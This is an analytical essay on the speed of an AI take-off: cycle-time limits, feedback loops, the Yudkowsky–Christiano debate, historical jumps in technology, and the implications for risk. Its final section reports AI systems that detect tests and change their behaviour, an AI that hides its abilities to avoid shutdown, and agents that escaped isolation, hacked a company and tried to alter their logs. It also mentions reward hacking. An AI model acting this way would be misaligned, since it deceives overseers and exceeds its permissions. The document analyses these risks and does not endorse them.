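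The minimum makes no difference for the first three years, so nobody could tell from growth in that period which path they were on. Ord makes the more general point that whether growth is singular depends on everything that happens later, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Any minimum cycle length prevents infinite growth, but a shorter minimum allows much faster growth. If the shortest possible cycle took a day instead of three months, 24 cycles would be complete by month 48 and capability would have grown about 17-million-fold. Ord gives good reasons to think a minimum exists but does not estimate it, and an estimate would be much more useful than the theorem for predicting the speed of a take-off.

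### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the model with λ and β, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it has grown 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a steady 10%. Because the growth rate rises without limit, capability eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is still finite after any number of months.

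Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind, dA/dt = kA log A, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord suggests that if A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, total progress might be proportional to A log A. In an equation without delays, such growth requires a fairly exact balance, which a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would upset. But if each cycle takes some minimum time, it happens whenever capability grows by a larger percentage in each cycle than in the one before.

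Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to the growth model that Chan and colleagues use. The difficulty of new ideas depends on the quality of software now, but the size of the AI workforce depends on its quality some fixed time ago. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, whatever the returns to research effort. With a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' central values, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, if quality took 6.4 months to rise from 10 to 100, it would reach 10,000 after another 6.4 months and 100 million after another. (The proof does not cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.)

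*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that the delay limits how fast gains can build up. If each gain leads to one twice as large a cycle later, and a cycle takes six months, then gains can double at most once every six months, however much research a company does in between. Take-off can still be very fast. In the paper's most extreme scenario, the delay stays at six months and AI goes from human level to superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. This is not a forecast, because the scenario uses invented values for feedback strength and places human level and superintelligence on an arbitrary scale.

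### From human pace to a plateau

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the cycles are about as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as AI approaches some upper limit.

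The fast exponential depends on each cycle multiplying capability by the same factor. If good ideas run out and each cycle adds only a fixed amount, growth eventually becomes linear. If better AI makes each cycle's percentage gain larger, the growth rate keeps rising even after the cycles stop getting shorter. Ord finds a constant factor plausible but has no data on it.

The final plateau could be far below the level of the best possible mind. Ord lists several limits that could stop progress earlier, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. An explosion might also stall because of a weakness in the system that started it. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

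Growth can also be dangerous even if its curve keeps the same shape. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves AI software, which is the process behind a software-driven explosion. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. The time each round of improvement takes varies greatly between loops, and even within the software loop.

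| Improvement | Delay now | What could shorten it | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: changing an existing model or the tools around it | Seconds to days, sometimes longer | Faster AI and automatic tests | Time to run and test each change |
| Software: training a new model | About three months or more | More efficient training, or more chips working in parallel | Steps that must follow one another, and chip speed |
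| Chip technology | Many months | Designs that existing factories can make without new equipment | Time to adapt factories and make the chips |
| Chip production | Years | Robots and faster construction methods | Time to build factories and the machines inside them |

Some hardware improvements take even longer. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

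A loop lasting seconds may not be enough to set off an explosion by itself. An AI agent could, for instance, keep rewriting its scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly because the model inside would stay the same. Fine-tuning and other post-training changes do more. Forethought cites an estimate that selected improvements of this kind are each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so one such improvement equals roughly 8 to 18 months of progress. A company might be able to add one in days, but it is unclear how many remain. If they run out, the company has to train a new model to go much further.

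The software loop could produce the most sudden change, but the slower loops may be more likely to last. Forethought very roughly estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could keep accelerating without help from the other two, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Software improvements depend on finding new ideas, whereas twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, as long as they have enough materials.

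Progress in the fast loop could shorten the delays in the slow ones, for example if better AI finds quicker ways to build chip factories. Forethought points out that fruit flies, whose brains are small computing devices, can double their numbers in days, so it is physically possible for such devices to multiply that fast. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and general-purpose chips may take longer to make. If effective compute doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days, whereas that much growth has recently taken three years. Forethought treats this as a conceivable upper limit rather than a forecast.

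So far, larger computing projects have tended to take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between planning and completion. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing at its recent pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. This evidence comes from construction by people, so it would be a weaker guide if robots did the building.

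### How much training runs slow the loop

Long training runs are probably the most important delay in a software-driven explosion. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. They mention that developers could get around the problem by continuing to improve the same model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

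Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines using efficiency gains to shorten training. Normally, when training becomes twice as efficient, a company trains a better model in the same time. It could instead train an equally good model in half the time. Forethought's central estimate is that software must double in quality about five times before research goes twice as fast. To halve the whole cycle time, a company must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two, so retraining slows the fastest explosions the most.

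This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI automates research while training still takes 100 or 30 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | 30-day runs at the start | 100-day runs at the start |
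|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. It could finish sooner if companies have already shortened their runs, or if they find large improvements that do not require retraining. Growth reaches infinity in the model because training can speed up without limit. If training had a minimum length, growth would stay finite, as in Ord's analysis, though it could still be very fast.

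Until recently, training runs were getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that companies would reach this limit around 2027 if the trend continued.

Very long training runs are wasteful because a company that starts later can use better methods and chips. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If methods and chips together improve at a rate *g*, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−*g*L), which is greatest when L = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. That makes *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, just under nine months. If algorithms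 improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month, giving companies a good reason to shorten their runs.

But even three-month runs would not rule out an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Compressing three years of progress into three months would require a single run to increase effective compute about a thousandfold, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If each run only doubled effective compute, the total increase would be 16-fold a year, not much faster than the recent tenfold. Larger gains per run could therefore make progress dramatically faster despite long cycles, but they could not make growth singular.

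Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Reports of better models would not show how long each generation takes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and that it may take more resources to check that each new system works.

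## Whether the take-off must be a distinct event

An intelligence explosion could be over within a year and still have no distinct starting point. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that there will be a sudden event, while gradualists such as Tyler expect an existing loop to keep getting stronger. Part of this disagreement is about words, because people who call the take-off "sudden", "discontinuous" or "discrete" can mean at least four different things.

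### Four meanings of "discrete"

Suppose a company releases a new AI system every six months, and each scores 10% higher than the last on some test, so the first three score 100, 110 and 121. If the next system scores 240 and later ones go back to gaining 10%, ability has jumped between one system and the next. If the next three score 157, 204 and 266 instead, the rate of progress has jumped from 10% to 30% per system, although no system is far ahead of the one before.

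Suppose the scores keep rising by 10%, but a system needs 130 points to do research without supervision. The step from 121 to 133 is another 10% gain, but it crosses that threshold and changes what the company can do. Or the company might release a new system every day. Gains of 10% would then double the score in about a week, too fast for people to respond, even though neither the score nor the percentage gain had jumped.

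Whether a take-off is too short depends on who has to respond to it. A company can change its safety tests in a month, but a parliament often needs more than a year to pass a law.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people often conflate speed with discontinuity. It counts progress as discontinuous only if AI's ability, or the rate at which it improves, jumps suddenly. Progress along a single accelerating curve can be extremely fast and still be continuous.

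### What the usual definitions measure

The three best-known definitions of take-off speed measure different things, and none of them directly detects a jump in ability.

| Definition | Start | End | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Roughly human-level AI | Superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | None fixed | First year in which world output doubles | No earlier four-year period in which it doubled |
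| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate all of them | No cut-off, only a length of time |

Bostrom's scale classifies take-offs by duration alone, so it relates to whether people have time to respond. A take-off with many jumps would still be slow on his scale if it lasted thirty years.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow take-off, which he defined as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. His definition therefore mainly tests whether growth jumps to a very high rate without passing through an intermediate one.

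AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, looked for earlier periods when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such doublings only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution would therefore have passed Christiano's test, and a take-off that failed it would have no precedent in the last 5,000 years.

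A smooth curve with no jumps can also fail the test. Suppose each doubling of output takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Output passes if that fraction is at least a quarter and fails if it is smaller.

Economic output can also be a misleading guide to AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on the economy until it is almost powerful enough to transform the economy. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and its output quadruples every year while all other output grows by 3%. Total output rises from 100 to 172 in three years, then to 367 in the fourth. The economy has more than doubled in a year without having doubled over the four years before, so it fails the test even though AI output grew at the same percentage rate throughout. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more generally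 against using economic growth to measure take-off speed.

Tom Davidson's report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy measures automation instead. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's take-off begins, so two people who both predict a three-year take-off may mean different periods.

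### The chain-reaction comparison

In his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky compared foom to a chain of nuclear fissions that has gone critical. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers. If each improvement in AI triggers *k* others of the same size, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … times the first improvement. When *k* is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.9 gives ten times the first improvement.

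| *k* | Total after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million | No limit |

If each generation's gain is 1.01 times the last, the total grows without limit, but the gains take about 70 generations to double. Crossing the threshold of 1 changes the eventual outcome but barely changes the pace, so over the first ten generations a loop just above the threshold is hard to tell from one just below it.

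This matters for a well-known exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, recounted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work like that, because there is a huge gap in behaviour between a *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The gap is real, but it takes many generations to appear. After 100 generations, the totals are 95 and 105. After 10,000 generations, they are 1,000 and about 22 million, but at three months per generation, a company would need 2,500 years to reach that point.

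A nuclear reaction is fast mainly because each generation takes so little time. Yudkowsky gives the figures for the first critical pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 by themselves, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

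To reach that point, Fermi's team would have had to raise the overall *k* by only 0.6%, from 1.0006 to about 1.0066, and the reaction would have become 1,200 times as fast. This threshold supports the idea of a distinct event much better than the crossing of 1 does. An AI feedback loop might at first need new chips to sustain itself and later need only software improvements. Its pace could then rise sharply after a small improvement, because it would no longer have to wait for factories. The size of the rise depends on how much shorter the software cycle is. If a round of chip building takes three years and a round of software improvement takes three months, the software loop is twelve times as fast.

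Yudkowsky cautions that he isn't arguing by analogy, and AI differs from the uranium pile in two important ways. First, better AI may itself raise *k*, whereas neutrons do not add uranium to the pile. Suppose *k* starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.01 each generation. The gains shrink for ten generations, to 57% of their original size, then grow again and pass their starting size after 22 generations. A graph of the gains would show no jump as *k* passed 1, only a low point. Second, an improvement to AI can go on helping researchers for years, but a neutron disappears when it causes a fission.

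### Why partial automation can end in a steep rise

A second calculation shows how the pace could rise steeply without any jump. Suppose AI can do a fraction *a* of research work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that part *s* times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If AI is 100 times as fast as people and takes over another tenth of the work each year, research speeds up as follows:

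| Time from the start | Share automated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 2 |
| 8 years | 80% | 5 |
| 9 years | 90% | 9 |
| 9.9 years | 99% | 50 |
| 10 years | 100% | 100 |

The speed of research doubles over the first five years and grows about elevenfold in the last year. The decade produces about 47 years' worth of progress at the old pace, 24 of them in the final year. Yet automation advances at the same rate throughout, and the speed-up passes through every value between 1 and 100. People who lived through it would probably still remember the tenth year as a distinct event.

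The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks done one after another, with no time spent waiting for experiments or checking the AI's work. It also assumes that AI does every automated task equally fast and as well as a person would. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. If AI were only ten times as fast as people, the speed-up would rise from 5 to 10 in the last year. If the last tenth of the work took five years to automate because the hardest tasks were left until the end, the steep part would also last five years.

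Yudkowsky could reject the calculation by denying that AI can do two thirds of groundbreaking research before it can do all of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* finds this reply implausible, because in some laboratories junior staff already do much of the work and rely on a brilliant professor for the rest. Anthropic's figures also show partial automation, but the share of R&D work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so automation may be far less steady than in the table.

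### The case for jumps

One reason to expect a jump is that human ability may cover only a narrow part of the range that AI will pass through. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Only specialists notice for years, and then everything changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. At that rate, it would go from 70 to 145 in about eight months. This is a threshold effect, since ability grows by the same factor each year but matters much more once it exceeds what people can do.

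How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability varies a lot between tasks. In chess, a program beat a human in tournament play in 1967, and another thirty years passed before one beat the world champion in a match. In Go, progress was much faster at the end, because DeepMind's program AlphaGo went well beyond the previous trend.

The other main precedent is the evolution of humans from apes. According to the same blog post, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase had little effect on the world. The second, which led to mathematics and spaceships, took about seven million of the 500 million years since animals first became common in the fossil record. At the same relative pace, AI research since 1955 would have gone from chimpanzee to human level in about a year.

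Christiano answered that evolution did not select for engineering ability. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at science, so a simple and powerful improvement could go unused for a long time. But AI companies look for anything that makes their systems more useful, and would find such improvements early. The blog post compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before remembering to set up a sales department, then goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have set one up at the start.

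Yudkowsky replied that humans did not evolve to build nuclear plants either. Evolution selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting brain could also do physics. This suggests that a small change in design can add many abilities at once. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's answer critically, but its author reports moving only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off as a result.

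Human evolution shows that a modest change to a brain can have enormous consequences, but current AI has developed in a different order. Language models learned to write essays and code before they could reliably pick up a cup, and they learned directly from what humans had already worked out. Hanson doubts that one change to the human brain was crucial. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain, and that evidence of an important difference in architecture could change his mind.

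Progress could also jump when someone adds a missing ingredient. A bomb with almost enough uranium for a chain reaction is far less powerful than one with enough. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may be similar, with most of the necessary parts producing little until someone adds the last one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes this from jumps that happen because few people were working on a problem. The Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession partly because so few people were trying to fly. So much money now goes into AI that neglect is no longer a plausible cause of a jump, and the case for a jump therefore depends on there being an ingredient without which the others are nearly useless.

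The last argument concerns spare computing power. If a company already owns the chips when AI first matches a human researcher, it can immediately run a huge number of copies, or give each one more time to think. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers. But a slightly weaker model would have been doing much of the same work on the same chips a few months earlier. And if computing power for experiments is scarce, even a large, sudden increase in labour might speed up progress only modestly.

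### The case for continuity

Christiano's main argument is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself. A slightly worse version of a transformative AI would still be very valuable, so somebody would build and sell it. He therefore expected very powerful AI to exist for years before incredibly powerful AI arrived, but he gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

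A slow take-off could bring superintelligence sooner, because if AI speeds up research a little before it can speed it up a lot, the field reaches human-level AI earlier than it would have without that help. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates this by redrawing one of Bostrom's graphs. In the original, progress changes pace abruptly at human level and again at Bostrom's crossover, while in the redrawn version it accelerates steadily and reaches the same level sooner.

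Although Yudkowsky does not dispute that there are always precursors, he denies that a precursor with most of the technology must have a similar share of the effect. His example is Bitcoin. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

He also gave two reasons why the public might see no gradual change even if the technology improved smoothly. Regulators could delay useful products for years, so he thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. And an AI that wanted to avoid being switched off could hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. Either could make economic growth look flat while AI got much better, so Christiano's test could fail even if his view of the technology were right.

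Hanson based his argument for continuity on the lesson he drew from Engelbart's project, that innovation depends on many small steps as well as a few large ones. He gave AI Impacts broader evidence. The performance of the best locomotive at each date, for example, rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He also used citation counts as a rough measure of how important each paper's idea is. The few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations, and the pattern is similar in every field. He accepted that AlphaGo was a larger step than usual, but thought computer science had produced steps of that size for seventy years.

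Citations are a weak measure of this, because an idea can be indispensable without getting many more citations than its rivals, and one paper can contain the last missing part of a system that needed hundreds. Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, a forecast that progress since then has made very hard to defend. He could still be right about the size of the steps, because many small steps can follow one another quickly, but they would then give much less warning than he expected.

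### Jumps in the history of technology

Yudkowsky and Christiano could each cite inventions that supported their view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists the atomic bomb and AlphaGo as examples of sudden progress, and ships and chess programs as examples of gradual progress. A systematic count of sudden and gradual cases is more informative than selected examples.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. The researchers extended each past trend and calculated how many years early a new record came. For example, if a measure at 600 has been rising by 2 a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the record came 95 years early. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They also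 judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| | Substantial jumps | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature.

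The researchers chose trends they thought were likely to contain jumps, so 12 out of 38 (32%) is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they happen often enough that it is hard to insist technology always advances smoothly.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) explains how gradual progress in the range of aircraft produced a sudden jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Planes got faster and flew further every year, but they set no record for the crossing until 1919, when one could fly the whole way, about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who followed the range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming.

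Whether something is a jump also depends on what people measure and what trend they expect. The first transatlantic cable was a jump of about 2,000 years of progress in how fast a 140-character message could be sent. But it needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but they may not have been any cheaper for the same energy. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits naval ships better.

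Some of Grace's findings support Christiano. Trends in single features of products, such as size or speed, had an average of 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Features were also jumpier than measures of overall performance. So if AI companies aim for general usefulness, it may rise more smoothly than the score on any one test. But the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. A sudden advance may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow.

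The study covered two trends in AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and found no substantial jump in either. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because measuring jumps in years of expected progress makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. METR's time horizon now doubles about every three and a half months, so even a thousandfold jump would count as less than three years, and a ten-year jump would require a single model with a horizon about 20 billion times longer than expected.

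### Growth modes in the world economy

The largest precedents are the farming and industrial revolutions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, later revised), Robin Hanson divides two million years of economic history into three periods, each with its own typical growth rate. World output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting period and about every 909 years in the farming period. He estimates an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial period, although output was still doubling only about every 15 years because the transition was not complete.

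Each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another began with a similar speedup, the economy would double in one to three weeks. Hanson opposes the idea that a single AI project could race ahead, but he takes seriously the possibility that the whole economy could speed up dramatically.

His model also estimates how sharp each transition was. The estimate is high for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and low for industry, which developed alongside farming and helped it. A transition can therefore be abrupt or gradual, depending on whether the new way of producing things replaces the old one or complements it. AI has so far mostly been used to assist researchers, which suggests a gradual change, but full automation would replace them and could make the change abrupt.

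The estimate of a few weeks is fragile because it rests on three modes and two transitions. Hanson also fitted a slightly different model with four modes, which matches the data almost as well and gives the next mode a doubling time of 18 days to four years.

The same history may contain no separate modes. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), by the economist David Roodman, fits a single accelerating curve with random shocks to output since 10,000 BC. The farming and industrial revolutions appear on his graph only as gentle waves. He estimates that the growth rate rises by about 0.55% for each 1% rise in output. Ignoring the shocks and a smaller correction, each doubling of output then takes about 68% as long as the one before, well above the quarter that Christiano's test requires. The curve therefore counts as continuous acceleration under that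 test, even though Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which physics rules out. He also acknowledges that his curve doesn't explain why growth per person in the leading economies has been remarkably steady for two centuries. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and could speed up greatly or collapse. His paper and Hanson's show that economic history cannot settle much about whether a take-off must be a distinct event, because twelve thousand years of rough estimates fit both a few distinct changes and one long acceleration.

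### What AI progress since 2020 shows

Each side could cite GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as evidence. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten post showed that successive GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well AI predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have used the trend to predict which abilities would appear at which point, or that one level of accuracy would be nearly useless and a slightly better one useful. Christiano responded by inviting Yudkowsky to name any other measure, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and said he would predict that it too would change gradually.

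The two eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving slightly better odds to an early win. Google DeepMind's AI systems scored 28 of the 42 points in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and the best systems reached gold with 35 in 2025. "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest" (AFP, July 2026) reported that two Chinese companies' systems had got full marks. The early gold favours Yudkowsky a little, but the top AI score rose steadily, by seven points, or one problem, a year.

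The rate of progress changed in 2024, when companies turned to reasoning models, and it has changed again at Anthropic since October 2025. The turn to reasoning models looks like the addition of a missing ingredient, as Yudkowsky's side would expect, but it roughly doubled the rate of progress and did not turn a weak system into a superhuman one.

Some successive systems have also differed greatly in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often with a real two-armed robot as GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. OpenAI's release of solutions to hundreds of open problems in October 2026 was plainly sudden to mathematicians, and it may be a good example of a threshold, because a small gain in ability can make many problems solvable at once. But it was sudden partly because OpenAI published the solutions together, and AI systems had been progressing from school competition problems to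 harder ones for several years.

On the whole, AI has improved more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did. Weaker versions came first, companies sold them, and AI is speeding up AI research before it can do the research alone. Christiano also expected investment in AI to become enormous, and it has. This doesn't rule out a later jump, since Yudkowsky also expected trends to look steady until shortly before the end.

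The economy has not yet followed the path Christiano described. World output still grows by about 3% a year, far below the 19% needed to double in four years, although AI can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If AI research keeps accelerating while most industries adopt AI slowly, output may not complete a four-year doubling before it doubles in a single year. The take-off would then count as fast by Christiano's test, even if every AI system had been only slightly better than the one before.

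## What a gradual or sudden take-off changes about the risk

One argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is that the makers of a superintelligent AI might get only one chance to give it the right goals. This argument depends heavily on a sudden take-off. Other routes to catastrophe require only fast progress or very capable AI, so they would remain even if each system were only slightly better than the one before.

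### A single chance to get it right

Suppose an AI goes within days from an experiment to a system that could overpower any government. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, they may find out only when it is too strong to switch off or retrain. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but people might not get the chance to learn from the first serious failure of such an AI. This version of the argument needs a sudden take-off, in which the system improves too quickly for anyone to correct it and gets so far ahead that nothing else can hold it back.

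Gradualists answer that no single system will matter so much. Developers can release an imperfect AI, see what goes wrong and fix the next version. In 2023, for instance, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, and later chatbots rarely behaved that way. On this view, AI will take over the world's work in many small steps. Similarly, if each generation of people were genetically enhanced a little more than the last, there would be no particular day when someone created "the superhuman".

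But the argument can be made without a sudden take-off. At some point AI may become strong enough that people could not contain it if it were misaligned. People can practise on the easier problem of weaker systems, and they could learn from a failed takeover by one of them, but neither would give them experience with a system that could succeed. A gradual take-off allows more practice before that point, but people would still have only one attempt at aligning a system that strong.

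The restated argument assumes that the means of containing AI do not keep up with AI. In a gradual take-off, people would have other AI systems of nearly the same strength to help them, so one misaligned system might never escape control. How much this helps depends on whether those other systems are trustworthy. If companies train all their systems in similar ways, the systems meant to catch a flaw may share it.

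### What learning from mistakes requires

Trial and error works only if people can see the failures, and tests would not reveal the failures of a model that behaves well only during tests. Christiano, who expects AI progress to be continuous, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

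Chan and colleagues describe a failure that people noticed. OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI and outside researchers investigated and published reports, which is how gradualists expect the world to learn. But if more capable agents had succeeded in altering the records, investigators might have had much less to learn from.

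Developers must also act on what they see. Paul Christiano said in an interview (Patel, 2026) that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be costly and painful. A company that held back a powerful system for safety reasons might lose it, or the techniques behind it, to thieves. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. A gradual take-off could even make stopping harder, because more investors, customers and public services come to depend on AI each year.

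The last requirement is that fixes for today's systems still work on stronger ones. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects better grading of AI's work to help for the next few generations of models. It should reduce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what people wanted. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the explosion, so people would rely on systems they cannot yet fully trust to make the next ones trustworthy.

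The size and timing of releases also determine how much anyone can learn. Ord warns that if AI speeds up its own development, each release may bring a larger gain, so society could miss the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. Suppose AI becomes uncontrollable at a thousand times today's effective compute. Nine weaker releases would come first if each release doubled effective compute, but only two if each multiplied it by ten. Frequent small releases can also cause trouble. If a company releases a new model every month and a flaw takes six months to understand and fix, the company will have released six more models by the time the fix is ready.

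### Three routes to harm

Chan and colleagues identify three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from AI, none of which requires a jump in ability.

| Route to harm | Does it need a high rate of progress? | Does it need a high final level? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress outpaces society's response | Yes | Only high enough for AI to do serious harm |
| People lose oversight and control | No, though speed leaves less time to notice | Yes |
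| Checks on power erode | Yes, if a small lead is to become decisive; no, if a government slowly automates its work | Yes |

The risk from the first route depends on how fast threats grow compared with defences. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence, so they might stay roughly in balance. Defence is harder in biology. AI could help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

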